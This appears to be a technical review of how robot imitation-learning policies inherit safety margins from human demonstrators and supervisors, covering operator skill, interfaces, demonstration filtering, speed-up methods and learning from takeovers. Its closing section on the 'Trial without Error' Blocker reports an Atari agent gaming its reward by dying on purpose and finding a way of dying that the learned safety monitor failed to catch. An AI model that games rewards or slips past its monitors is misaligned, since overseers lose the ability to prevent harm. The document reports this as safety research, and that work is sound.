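For the same number of demonstrations, the operators' skill made a large difference. Adding the worse operators' recordings to the better operators' recordings lowered success from 59% to 47% for the policy without memory, but raised it from 66% to 73% for the policy with memory. Part of the improvement probably came from having twice as much data. Two hundred recordings from the experienced operator gave a higher success rate, 84%.

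On an easier task, moving a can between bins, the operators' skill made little difference to the policy with memory, which reached 99% with the better operators' recordings and 92% with the worse operators'.

Mandlekar and colleagues also tested policies that can output only one action per situation. Success fell on the six operators' data, by as much as 58% in relative terms on a two-armed task. This is consistent with the danger of averaging different strategies, though they did not check how the policies failed.

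They also compared human demonstrations with recordings from simulated agents at different stages of training. On the can task, a method meant to pick out the good parts of mixed data scored 75% with the simulated agents' recordings, against 69% for the policy with memory. With the six operators' recordings, it scored 63%, against 100%. The researchers point out that people respond to more than the current observation, including their own past actions and the control device. A method that can filter out mistakes in simulated agents' recordings may therefore fail to do so in human demonstrations.

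In a simpler test, one person recorded both a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. Some methods used information about which attempts had succeeded, but the best of them completed the task only 75% of the time.

All of these figures measure task success, so a policy with a needlessly wide margin could score 100%. The less skilled operators took longer, but the success rates do not show whether they also left more room or touched things on the way.

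A single grade per person can also go out of date. In the Maniformer study, six operators collected data continuously for five to seven weeks. They began at about 180–400 successful items per hour and ended at 790–1,030. A data set gathered over that time contains both beginner and expert demonstrations from the same people.

### Interfaces and teaching methods

The same person can look skilled with one device and clumsy with another. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025), one demonstrator taught three tasks by guiding the robot arm by hand, moving a virtual reality controller, and pushing a SpaceMouse, a knob that works like a joystick. The demonstrator recorded 100 demonstrations of each task with each method, and the researchers tested each policy 20 times.

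Hand-guiding gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It worked badly for pressing a sanitiser pump, because the system recorded the arm's positions but not the force of the person's push. Replaying the positions failed to press the pump, and the researchers' correction made the movements jerky. Anyone who saw only the data might have wrongly concluded that the demonstrator's skill had changed.

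In a separate study with 12 students, participants needed less practice with hand-guiding but found it the most physically demanding method. Most said they would use remote control to collect data on a large scale. Li and colleagues suggest combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with many remote-controlled ones. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations produced a 75% success rate, compared with 70% for 100 hand-guided ones, a difference of one success in 20 trials.

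*Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026) compared the VR controller and the SpaceMouse in a study of 25 participants. Success rates were similar on two tasks that allowed slow, separate movements (94% and 78% with VR, 84% and 77% with the SpaceMouse). VR did better on tasks that needed one quick movement. Participants flipped an object in a pan in 31% of attempts with VR and in none with the SpaceMouse, and they pulled a sheet of paper from under a bottle in 51% of attempts with VR and 33% with the SpaceMouse.

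The SpaceMouse smooths out sudden movements, so recordings made with it could make operators seem careful when the device kept them from moving fast. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the researchers did not record the robot's path or train any policies. Everyone used the VR controller first, so practice may have improved the SpaceMouse results and tiredness may have worsened them.

Maniformer came closer to measuring safety by recording contact forces. An experienced operator opened a door with a controller that yields to resistance and with a stiffer one that tries to reach the commanded position even when blocked. With the yielding controller, 100% of attempts succeeded, and the peak force in representative recordings was 35 newtons. With the stiff one, 83% succeeded, and the peak force was 121 newtons. An operator using the stiff controller has good reason to approach the door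 more cautiously, but a policy running on a yielding robot would not need that caution.

### What consistency measures reward

Engineers rarely know which operator is best, so they often judge demonstrations by their consistency. Sakr and colleagues define demonstration quality by how consistently an operator repeats a task. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* measures this consistency for the length and jerkiness of movements, dividing the standard deviation of each across an operator's successful attempts by its mean. A lower value means greater consistency.

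The same calculation would favour cautious operators if it were applied to clearance, because it divides the scatter by the margin. If two operators both vary by 1 cm, the one who keeps a 5 cm margin scores 0.20, while the one who keeps 12 cm scores 0.08 and looks more than twice as consistent.

Li and colleagues use a measure based on work by Belkhale and colleagues, which asks whether demonstrators act alike in similar situations. For each recorded situation s and action a, it finds the K most similar situations in the data set D, averages the actions taken there, and squares the difference:

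$$\text{action variance} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\Big(a - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\hat a \in \text{nearest } K}\hat a\Big)^2$$

A detour repeated the same way each time adds nothing to this total, however long it is. Demonstrations that use two different safe routes around an obstacle add a great deal, and so does an operator who slows down for a person the robot's camera cannot see. Low variance means the data are easy to imitate, but the margins may still not suit the robot.

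The novice study also found that tidier demonstrations do not always produce better policies. In a simulation, 18 novices and four experts used a robot hand to put a mug in a box. The novices were split into three groups of six, and each group saw a different picture of the hand. Novices who saw the normal picture succeeded in 53% of attempts and moved the hand about 30% further than the experts, who succeeded in 90%. Novices whose picture highlighted the thumb and index finger succeeded in 74% of attempts and were the most consistent group on four of five measures.

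The researchers then trained policies on equal numbers of successful demonstrations from each group. When the policy received a three-dimensional scan of the scene, the highlighted group's demonstrations gave the lowest success rate of the three novice groups after 400 time steps, at 46%. The same group's demonstrations gave the highest rate of the three, 57%, when the policy instead received the positions of points on the hand and the mug. The experts' demonstrations gave 62% with the scan and 70% with the points. The groups were small and the researchers measured only task success, but the reversal suggests that a score based on the operator alone cannot determine how useful a demonstration is to a particular learner.

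### Filtering and weighting demonstrators

An engineer who trusts consistent operators more can weight each operator by the inverse of their variance. In the glass example, the 5 cm operator has a scatter of 1 cm and the 12 cm operator a scatter of 3 cm, so the first counts nine times as much and the weighted average is 5.7 cm. If the scatters were swapped, the average would be 11.3 cm. The same robot facing the same hazard would therefore be bold in one case and cautious in the other.

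Other methods estimate demonstrators' expertise from the data or, like *Learning to Discern* (2023), use preferences between demonstrations to help separate good ones from poor ones. Those preferences can reflect how much caution the people judging the demonstrations like to see. If they prefer demonstrations that look careful, the filter will keep the ones with the widest safety margins.

Filtering demonstrations can widen a safety margin even if the filter's criteria have nothing to do with caution. In *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) collected about 160 examples of each of three manoeuvres from 25 amateurs in a flight simulator. They scored each example on features such as the roundness of its loops, then trained autopilots on all the examples or on the best 90%, 75% or 60%.

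For a climbing loop followed by a half-roll on the way down, the autopilot trained on the best 60% flew the best shape. However, it would start the manoeuvre only at about 200 knots, although 140 knots was enough and the aircraft's top speed was 240. The researchers called this strange, did not explain it, and chose the 75% version instead. Perhaps the pilots who entered faster also flew rounder loops, so the filter kept their habit of building up speed along with their good technique. The researchers tested each autopilot only five times, so the 60% version's ranking is uncertain, but a shape score alone would not have shown the extra 60 knots.

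Rejecting attempts that touch an obstacle has a more predictable effect. Suppose two operators both aim to clear a wall by 1 cm, one with a scatter of 0.5 cm and the other with a scatter of 2 cm. After an engineer deletes the collisions, the remaining attempts clear the wall by an average of 1.03 cm for the steady operator and 2.0 cm for the unsteady one, who therefore appears about twice as cautious.

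This selection can exclude most attempts. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator had five seconds per attempt to guide a simulated robot to its goal without contact. Only 10 of 230 attempts qualified as complete demonstrations, and those ten are a poor guide to the margins the operator intended.

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, have people demonstrate with a handheld gripper and use a model of the robot to predict how closely it could follow each movement. A movement scores 1 if the robot can reproduce it exactly, and the score falls towards 0 as the predicted error grows. They exclude from training any moment that scores below 0.7, and the whole demonstration if ten or more such moments occur in a row.

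The system also shows demonstrators their scores afterwards, or makes the gripper vibrate when they do something the robot cannot follow. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) observes that work on data quality mostly filters recordings after collection instead of helping operators improve. In Takahashi and colleagues' experiment, 15 people demonstrated inserting a peg. Policies trained without feedback failed in all 150 trials. Success rose to 66% with vibration, 78% with the display and 90% with both.

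Success in this task required the robot to avoid an obstacle and stay within its workspace, so the figures partly measure safety. All participants worked without feedback first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Filtering mattered much less than feedback once there was enough good data. When participants received both kinds of feedback, filtering raised success from 32% to 76% if the policy learned from only the first half of the demonstrations, but only from 88% to 90% if it learned from all of them.

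Unlike consistency scores, this method compares the demonstration with the learner's own abilities. But it detects only movements that are too fast for the robot or outside its reach. A needlessly wide or slow movement still gets a full score if the robot can follow it perfectly.

Filters can also discard the most instructive parts of a recording. Suppose the arm drifts to 1 cm from the obstacle and the operator steers it back to 5 cm. Deleting the recording removes the bad example of getting too close, but also removes an example of how to recover. An engineer could instead exclude only the actions that led to the drift and keep the correction. Keeping corrections matters most for policies that will make mistakes, as the brittle flight autopilots did.

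Movements that look wasteful may gather information. Maniformer tested whether a robot could pick up a block outside its view with the nearer hand. Policies trained on demonstrations in which operators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it chose the correct hand in 50% and 53% of trials, no better than guessing. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the resulting policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. It also completed the task in 60% of trials, compared with 33% and 40% for the others. A filter that favoured short paths would have removed the leaning movement that improved these results.

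### Fatigue during data collection

Tired operators pose a different statistical problem from inconsistent ones, because recordings from the same shift are not independent. If every pair of recordings has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With a scatter of 3 cm and a correlation of 0.2 between recordings, the average of 100 recordings is typically off by 1.4 cm. If the recordings were independent, it would be off by 0.3 cm. Recording for longer in the same shift barely reduces the error, but spreading the work over several days would help.

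The robot experiments offer only indirect evidence of how fatigue affects margins. The Maniformer team measured how long people could work before they reported discomfort, in nine sessions with each type of display. The averages were 62 minutes with an ordinary screen, 63 minutes with a 3D screen and 19 minutes with a VR headset. These averages exclude two unusually short sessions for the 3D screen and two for the headset. Including them would reduce the averages to about 54 and 16 minutes. These figures could help in deciding how long a shift should last, but they don't show whether clearance or speed changes as people tire.

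Laboratory sessions can be much shorter than a working day. *FOMI* (2026), which compared devices for recording demonstrations, had three novices work in 10-minute sessions with 2-minute breaks. The operator who produced 10 usable demonstrations from 230 attempts rated the effort at 90, but worked for only an hour in total. The rating doesn't measure how the operator's movements changed over that hour.

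The driving experiments give little basis for guessing whether tired demonstrators would leave more room or less, since some tired drivers left more and others left less. In Takahashi and colleagues' experiment, the people who received feedback produced movements that suited the robot better as they went along, and this kind of improvement could hide the effects of tiredness. A direct test would need operators who had stopped improving to repeat the same task with the same obstacle at the start and end of a full shift.

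## Robot experiments on slow demonstrations

Researchers have tested demonstrators' slowness more thoroughly than any other part of their safety margin. An engineer can speed up a recording without changing the arm's path, train a policy on the result and measure how often the policy completes the task. If the success rate holds, the slowness was excess caution for that robot and task. If the rate falls, either the task needed the time or the robot could not keep up.

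### Why remote operators are slow

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, observe that even people with more than 100 hours of practice cannot move a robot arm as fluently as their own hands. They cannot see the scene clearly from every side or feel what the gripper touches. The arm is also built differently from a human one, and the equipment adds a delay, which in extreme cases makes people alternate between moving and waiting. Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *VOLT*, point out that operators also go slowly deliberately, to avoid mistakes, because a policy depends on the quality of its demonstrations.

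A cloned policy reproduces this pace because the computer records commands at fixed intervals. If an operator moves the arm at 5 cm per second and the computer records 20 commands per second, each command moves the arm 2.5 mm. A policy that predicts these commands accurately and issues them at the same rate will also move at 5 cm per second, even if the arm could go ten times faster. It learns hesitations in the same way, since a two-second pause adds 40 commands to stay still to the training data.

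Two sets of measurements disagree about where operators lose time. In *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) analysed human recordings from the simulated robomimic tasks. Operators used only a third to two-thirds of the movement that the controller allowed per step. Their speed far from the object was 0.88 to 1.33 times their speed near it, so they were slow almost everywhere.

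Moon and colleagues found a clearer pattern in DROID, a large collection of demonstrations on real teleoperated arms. When the arm was 2–4 cm of travel from the point where the gripper opened or closed, it moved at 45% of its speed in open space. People using a handheld gripper slowed only to 67% at the same distance. If the two groups' tasks were comparable, teleoperation caused about two-fifths of the slowing near a grasp, and the grasp itself caused the rest. This estimate is rough because the tasks were not matched.

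### Finding stretches that tolerate speed

The simplest way to speed up a policy is to skip some of its commands while it runs. When Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues tried this with an arm pushing a cup, the arm sometimes skipped lining up its gripper behind the cup, and failed. Consecutive camera images also differed more than they had in training. Retraining on thinned-out recordings worked more consistently, but success still fell when the researchers sped up every part of the task.

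DemoSpeedup therefore downsamples some parts of a demonstration more than others. It assumes that people's actions vary less where a task demands precision. For example, a hand can reach a cup by many paths, but only a few grips will lift it. The method has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary policy on the original recordings.
2. At each recorded moment, sample many actions from this policy and measure how widely they spread. The measure is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the estimated probability of each sampled action. It is low when the samples cluster around one action.
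3. Divide each recording into precise stretches, where entropy is low, and casual ones, where it is high.
4. Thin out the casual stretches more heavily than the precise ones, and train a new policy on the result.

With one of the two kinds of policy Guo and colleagues tested, this roughly halved the time for 11 simulated tasks. Success rose on five tasks, stayed the same on three and fell by one or two percentage points on the other three. Skipping every other command at run time lowered success by about 8 points on average.

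They also collected 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks on a real two-armed robot. The table gives the results for the other kind of policy.

| Task | Original pace | DemoSpeedup |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a cup | 15 of 30, 15.7 s | 23 of 30, 7.5 s |
| Sort bottles | 32 of 40, 39.3 s | 38 of 40, 18.3 s |
| Disconnect a toy bomb's battery | 6 of 27, 35.7 s | 11 of 27, 19.2 s |
| Put away kitchenware | 19 of 33, 61.1 s | 17 of 33, 39.2 s |
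| Scan bags on a conveyor | 28 of 30, 13.4 s | 25 of 30, 6.2 s |
| The same conveyor at twice the speed | 7 of 30, 13.0 s | 27 of 30, 6.0 s |

The slow policy missed most of the bags on the fast conveyor, so moving slowly is not always the cautious choice. Guo and colleagues suggest that faster policies may also succeed more often on other tasks because they make fewer decisions, each of which could introduce an error.

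Retraining could remove much of the slowness without identifying the stretches that required precision. On two simulated tasks, retraining at a constant double speed gave success rates of 80% and 27%, close to DemoSpeedup's 81% and 30%, although DemoSpeedup was faster. At a constant triple speed, the rates fell to 47% and 7%. Identifying those stretches therefore mattered mainly for going beyond double speed.

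Entropy measures how much demonstrators agree, not how much care the task needs. If an operator always moves slowly along the same wide detour, the method will classify the detour as precise and preserve much of its slowness. Conversely, operators may carry a full glass of water along many different paths. The high entropy could lead the method to speed up the motion, even though moving the glass quickly along any of those paths could spill the water.

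VOLT addresses this problem by giving a video of the demonstration to a vision-language model. The model marks the stretches that need care, such as carrying a full cup, and the method speeds up only the rest. The resulting policies ran up to 2.57 times as fast as policies trained on the raw demonstrations, with similar success rates. The method depends on the model recognising, for example, that the cup is full and that water spills.

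*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the speed while the policy runs. The policy predicts whether each movement is critical, and the system uses a slow setting for critical movements and a fast one for the rest. A movement counts as critical if it has a complicated shape or, in another version, if the gripper opens or closes during it. The system also keeps successive predictions consistent and uses a controller that follows fast movements more accurately.

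In simulation, SAIL moved a can in 1.8 seconds instead of 5.5, while success fell from 97% to 92%. It placed a square nut on a rod in 6.4 seconds instead of 7.6, with success rates of 86% and 83%. The smaller gain suggests that the nut task had less time to spare.

The real-robot trials covered seven tasks, with ten attempts at each. SAIL succeeded more often than an ordinary policy sped up by the same factor on six of the tasks. Arachchige and colleagues did not compare it with a policy running at the demonstrators' pace, so the trials do not show that the original slowness was unnecessary. SAIL stacked cups in only four of ten attempts, for example, and a slower robot might have done better.

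On the seventh task, wiping a board, SAIL succeeded on seven attempts and the ordinary sped-up policy on nine. The researchers suspect that SAIL's stiffer controller could not adapt to sustained contact at high speed. In simulation, momentum sometimes caused the faster arm to throw the can out of the workspace.

### Borrowing the pace of faster people

Moon and colleagues take the new pace from people who move faster. They train a model, called a speed prior, to predict how quickly a demonstrator would follow each part of a path. Its inputs are the path's shape, images from a camera on the wrist and the task instruction. It learns from both teleoperated and handheld demonstrations, with a label for each kind. To retime a teleoperated recording, the researchers ask the model how fast a handheld demonstrator would follow the same path. The new time at which the arm reaches distance s along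 the path is

$$\hat{t}(s) = \int_0^s \frac{ds'}{\hat{v}(s')}$$

where v̂ is the predicted speed. The distance s also counts rotation and gripper movement. It does not grow during a pause, so pauses disappear from the new timing. Suppose an operator takes 8 seconds to move 30 cm, including a two-second hesitation. If the model predicts 10 cm per second for the first 20 cm and 5 cm per second for the last 10 cm, the retimed movement takes 4 seconds and follows the same path.

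Retiming DROID in this way sped up the arm by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases but only 1.28 in open space. DemoSpeedup instead speeds up most where precision matters least. The two results are compatible because a grasp can require care and also be where teleoperation adds the most hesitation.

For a test with real cups, the team recorded 412 handheld demonstrations of stacking three cups and took the faster pace from the shortest quarter of them. The extra time here came from slower attempts with the same device, not from teleoperation. A policy trained on the original timing took 6.02 seconds and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. The retimed policy took 4.40 seconds at the median predicted pace. At a pace near the fast end of the predictions, it took 3.50 seconds and again succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. These 30-trial tests suggest that about 2.5 of the original 6 seconds were unnecessary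 for this robot and task.

A policy trained on just the fastest quarter of episodes succeeded in only 9 of 30 trials, and its successful attempts took an average of 7.14 seconds. It had 98 episodes to learn from, so lack of data may explain much of the failure.

A similar result with DROID is harder to explain by a lack of data. The researchers trained a policy on the fastest 16,609 of the 74,546 episodes, which ran at 1.5 times the pace of the full set. The policy moved only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all the episodes and succeeded no more often. Perhaps many of the fast episodes came from tasks that anyone can do quickly. The policy would then have learned which tasks are quick rather than how to do a given task faster.

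On 120 simulated tasks, a policy trained on retimed DROID recordings succeeded in 61% of attempts at about 2.4 times the original speed. When the original policy was sped up uniformly by about the same factor, it succeeded in 53%, and its movements had about twice as much jerk. At its normal speed, the original policy succeeded in 46%, but any attempt that ran over the time limit counted as a failure, so this does not prove that slowness made its movements worse.

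Oh, Domae and Yagi (2026), in *EgoSpeedUp*, use the speed of people working with their bare hands as the reference. They divide each task into four phases and compare how long the robot's operator and the bare-handed people spend on each. If the operator's recording of a phase has three times as many frames, the method speeds up that phase by a factor of three, but it never slows a phase down.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks, one with a rope, which a quick swing helps to straighten, and one with a tower of blocks, which sudden acceleration can topple. Across the two tasks, the method raised the success rate by an average of 25 percentage points and cut the time of successful attempts by 36.5%.

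However, phases were sped up only about half as much as matching human timing would have required, because Oh and colleagues compared numbers of recorded frames, and they recorded people about 20 times per second but the robot only about 10. A phase that took the operator four times as long as a person's bare hands was therefore sped up only by a factor of two. The experiment supports using people's pace to decide which phases to speed up most, but it does not show that a robot should move at human speed. A gripper without touch sensors also cannot feel a block begin to slip, as a hand can.

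### The controller's limit

Most of these methods treat a drop in success as a sign that part of the demonstration needed more care. Li, Liu and Zhao argue that much of the drop has a simpler, mechanical cause. The controller in their simulations can move the arm at most 5 cm along each axis per command. If an engineer doubles the speed by merging pairs of commands, two 2 cm movements become one 4 cm movement, which the arm can perform, but two 3 cm movements become one 6 cm movement, and the arm stops 1 cm short. The training data then contain a movement that the robot cannot make, and the policy is trained as if the arm completed it.

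On a can-moving task, speeding up all the recordings by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3 made 30%, 60% and 72% of the merged commands exceed the limit. The retrained policies succeeded in 87%, 60% and 1% of attempts. The researchers' alternative merges commands only while their sum stays within the limit. The table shows the results when it could merge at most two commands at a time. Times are average control steps per successful attempt, at 20 steps per second.

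| Training recordings | Moving a can | Placing a square nut | Hanging a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original timing | 92%, 110 steps | 62%, 168 steps | 16%, 536 steps |
| Everything 1.5 times as fast | 87%, 91 steps | 72%, 131 steps | 8%, 450 steps |
| Everything twice as fast | 60%, 83 steps | 64%, 110 steps | 0% |
| Merged within the limit | 96%, 92 steps | 76%, 115 steps | 24%, 339 steps |

The rule speeds up a demonstration only where the demonstrator moved more slowly than the robot could. Demonstrations from a machine-trained policy were a useful check, because they already used about 95% of the allowed movement. On a simple lifting task, the rule barely changed these recordings, and success stayed at about 65%. Doubling their speed instead reduced success from 66% to 30%.

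Staying within the limit is not enough by itself. Among recordings with the same overall speed-up and the same share of impossible commands, success still varied by up to nine points depending on where those commands fell. Merging commands while the gripper was closing lowered one policy's success on the nut task by 26 points. A larger pretrained policy succeeded in 71% of attempts with the rule, compared with 87% at its original pace. All of these experiments were in simulation.

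The study also tested how far a robot could stray from its path before it failed. The success rate stayed almost normal until the deviation reached 40–90 mm, depending on the task, then dropped to between 15% and 40%. A robot that works well at 1.5 times the demonstrated speed may therefore fail at only a slightly higher speed.

A better controller can also make a task look less demanding. In Moon and colleagues' towel-folding test, a policy trained on the original timing succeeded in 4 of 30 trials with a standard controller and in 29 with a controller that planned within the robot's limits. Someone who tested only the standard controller might have blamed the failures on the pace of the demonstrations.

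### Demonstrators with a restricted joystick

Retiming keeps the demonstrator's path, but an awkward interface can distort the path as well. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied a joystick that moved a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so a person had to move the arm sideways, then forwards, then down, although it could do all three together. The paper, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, assumes that such demonstrators do as well as their controls allow.

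The method uses the demonstrations to measure progress towards the goal, then lets the robot find its own route by trial and error. A state that the demonstrator reached k steps before the goal gets a score of δ^k, where δ is slightly below 1. If δ = 0.95, a state 20 steps away scores 0.36 and one 10 steps away scores 0.60. The robot earns a reward when it moves to a state with a higher score.

An earlier version of this idea gave low scores to states that no demonstrator had visited, which discouraged shortcuts. The new method looks for stretches of the robot's own attempts that begin and end in states whose scores it can estimate confidently. It then gives intermediate scores to the states in between. In a small grid, the demonstrators went along the top and down the right-hand side, while the learner could also move diagonally. Only the new method found the diagonal shortcut. On a real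 arm picking up an object, a cloned policy took 100 seconds and the new method took 12.

This removes much more of the interface's influence than retiming does, but it also removes the demonstrator's other reasons for a detour, because the score measures only progress towards the goal. If the operator went round the edge of a table to avoid a colleague, the robot could learn to cut across the middle unless the engineer added a separate penalty for coming close to people. The method also needs a clearly defined goal and a place where the robot can practise safely.

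### Slowness as a sign of precision

The success of these methods does not mean that a demonstrator's speed contains no useful information. People slow down when they need to be accurate, and Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, used this habit to make training safer. Their robot practises a task and hands control to a person when it estimates a high risk of collision. The better-performing of their two versions calculates

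$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{uncertainty of the robot's policy}}{\text{mean human speed} + \text{standard deviation of human speed}}$$

Suppose people move at 10 cm per second, give or take 3 cm, in the open, but at 2 cm per second, give or take 0.5 cm, in a narrow gap. The divisor, which is the average speed plus the variation, falls from 13 to 2.5, so the same uncertainty counts as about five times as risky in the gap. The demonstrators' speed indicates where the space is tight, so the robot needs no map of the obstacles.

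Four people with robotics experience taught an arm to reach a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance. With the new method, all attempts during training succeeded, compared with about 40% for a method that used only the policy's uncertainty. After training, the robot working alone succeeded in every test, compared with 43% of shaft tests and 55% of ring tests with the other method. The new method also led to fewer requests for help.

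The set-up made speed unusually informative. The robot followed the person's hand directly, and participants practised with narrower and narrower gaps until they succeeded consistently. Bells told them how much time remained, which gave them a reason to move quickly in open space. Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that a person who values speed over safety might rush through a narrow gap. A person who slows down because the gripper blocks their view would cause the opposite error, since the robot would treat an easy stretch as a dangerous one.

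### Telling the two apart

We can rarely tell from a recording made with one interface whether a slow stretch is due to the task or the equipment. Recording the same task with a second interface can help, for example by having a person move a glass of water with a joystick and then with a handheld gripper.

| Part of the task | Joystick | Handheld gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the glass | 4 s | 2 s |
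| Carrying it | 6 s | 5.5 s |
| Setting it down | 5 s | 2.5 s |

Reaching for the glass and setting it down take twice as long with the joystick as with the handheld gripper, but carrying it takes only a little longer. So the joystick probably accounts for half the time spent reaching and setting down, while something common to both recordings, most likely the water, limits the speed of carrying. The handheld gripper still slows down to set the glass on the table, so some of that caution may be worth keeping.

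This comparison cannot reveal a habit that the person has with both devices, or the right speed for the robot, which may move more smoothly than a human arm or grip less securely. The engineer can find that speed by speeding up one part of the demonstration at a time on the robot. If carrying the glass in 4 seconds spills no more water than carrying it in 6, the extra 2 seconds were excess caution for that robot. If it spills more, a second trial with a better controller could show whether the cause was the water or the robot's poor tracking.

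Some systems automate part of this search. *SpeedTuning* (2026) leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a second one, by trial and error, to set its speed. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues object that trial-and-error methods typically need millions of interactions. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a controller that checks the actions the policy proposes at each available speed against the robot's motion limits and the task context before choosing. This can rule out speeds that the robot cannot achieve, but recognising a full glass still depends on what the system includes in the context.

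Small trials can also miss rare failures. A robot that succeeds in 29 of 30 attempts could have a true failure rate as high as about 17%. Two policies with the same score could therefore drop cups at considerably different rates.

### Speed and people nearby

These experiments mostly measure task success, completion time, smoothness and whether the robot stays within its mechanical limits, and rarely measure danger to people. Moon and colleagues ran their real-robot tests in a controlled laboratory and state that use near people would require more safety validation.

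The difference matters because slowness that is unnecessary for stacking cups can still be useful to someone standing beside the robot. In Moon and colleagues' simulations, the arm's peak speed was 0.30 m/s with the original policy and 0.52 m/s with the retimed policy, which ran at about 2.4 times the original's average speed. For the same moving mass, an impact at the higher peak speed would have three times the energy. At those speeds, the arm would also reach a colleague 40 cm away in about 0.8 seconds instead of 1.3, leaving less time for the person to move or the robot to stop.

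A lower jerk score does not offset this, since a smooth movement can still hit someone. To find out whether the slowness protected people, an engineer could run both policies beside a moving dummy and compare how often the arm touches it and with how much force.

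## Learning from the moments when a supervisor takes over

A learner can also inherit a safety margin from a supervisor who watches it work. The supervisor takes control when the robot's or car's behaviour looks unsafe and hands control back once the danger has passed. The system records when each takeover happens, so the supervisor's sense of how close is too close becomes training data.

### From takeovers to a boundary

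The inference usually has five steps.

1. The learner acts, and the system records every situation it reaches.
2. If the supervisor does nothing, the system treats the situation as good enough.
3. If the supervisor takes over, the system treats the situation as too close to danger.
4. Training fits a boundary between the two groups, or penalises the learner for reaching situations in the second.
5. The learner tries again, and the supervisor watches the new behaviour.

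Methods differ in how directly they use the timing of takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which gives the learner a negative reward at the moment a takeover begins. *MILE* (2025) assumes that supervisors take over when they predict a failure, and learns both from takeovers and from the times when supervisors don't take over. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trains its policy only on the supervisor's corrections. Timing still matters there because it determines which situations receive a correction.

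Steps 2 and 3 can both go wrong. A supervisor who does nothing may have been looking elsewhere. A takeover prevents anyone from finding out whether the learner would have stopped in time, so when a nervous supervisor takes over too early, the takeover produces no evidence of the mistake.

### Nervous, tired and distracted supervisors

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a colleague at 0.4 m/s, and coming closer than 0.5 m is dangerous. A supervisor who starts to feel uneasy at distance d needs t seconds to take control. At speed v, the system therefore records the takeover at

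$$\text{recorded distance} = d - vt$$

The table applies this to five invented supervisors.

| Supervisor | Uneasy at | Delay | Recorded takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.8 m | 0.5 s | 0.6 m |
| Nervous | 1.2 m | 0.5 s | 1.0 m |
| Tired | 0.8 m | 1.0 s | 0.4 m |
| Distracted half the time | 0.8 m | 0.5 s or 1.5 s | 0.6 m or 0.2 m |
| Nervous and slow | 1.2 m | 1.5 s | 0.6 m |

A learner that treats the recorded distance as the limit will keep twice the necessary distance after training with the nervous supervisor, but may come 10 cm inside the danger zone after training with the tired one.

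The attentive supervisor and the nervous, slow one produce identical records. An engineer could tell them apart by also running the arm at 0.2 m/s. At that speed, the attentive supervisor would take over at 0.7 m and the slow one at 0.9 m. Dividing the change in distance by the change in speed gives each person's delay. This works only if each person becomes uneasy at the same distance whatever the speed, but many would probably become uneasy at a greater distance when the arm moves faster.

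Correcting for the delay alone could make the margin worse. The slow supervisor may feel uneasy at 1.2 m because they know they are slow. Removing the delay from the record would then move the boundary from 0.6 m to 1.2 m, and the learner would keep a margin meant for a slow supervisor even though it isn't as slow.

*I3L* labels the half second before each takeover (15 frames at 30 frames per second) separately from the rest of the recording. Treating the start of this window as the takeover would recover the attentive supervisor's boundary of 0.8 m exactly, but would put the tired supervisor's boundary at 0.6 m.

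Just watching a robot is also tiring. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) points out that this kind of training needs a constantly vigilant expert, and that nobody can predict how many corrections the learner will need.

### A model that learned to block

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a model could take over the supervisor's job. Two of the researchers supervised programs learning to play three Atari games. For about 4.5 hours per game, the supervisor watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome the team had defined as a catastrophe. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and the Blocker supervised the rest of the training at full speed.

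In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the programs still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame without supervision to 0.0001 with it.

In Pong, the team arbitrarily defined moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, although it does no harm in the ordinary game. The Blocker prevented every such move, even by a program that had previously been rewarded for making them. A model that imitates blocking decisions can therefore learn to block actions that a supervisor fears without reason as accurately as it learns to block real hazards.

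The researchers also made the Blocker more cautious than its supervisors. It blocked any action whose estimated danger exceeded a cut-off, which they set low so that the Blocker would miss as few catastrophes as possible. They suggest starting with a very low cut-off and raising it until the program can learn the task. This leaves in place any unnecessary blocking that doesn't stop the program from learning.

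Supervisors' mistakes mattered in the game Road Runner, where a program could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the program found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen that the Blocker did not recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

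Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

$$\text{time} = \text{seconds per frame} \times \text{frames per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}$$

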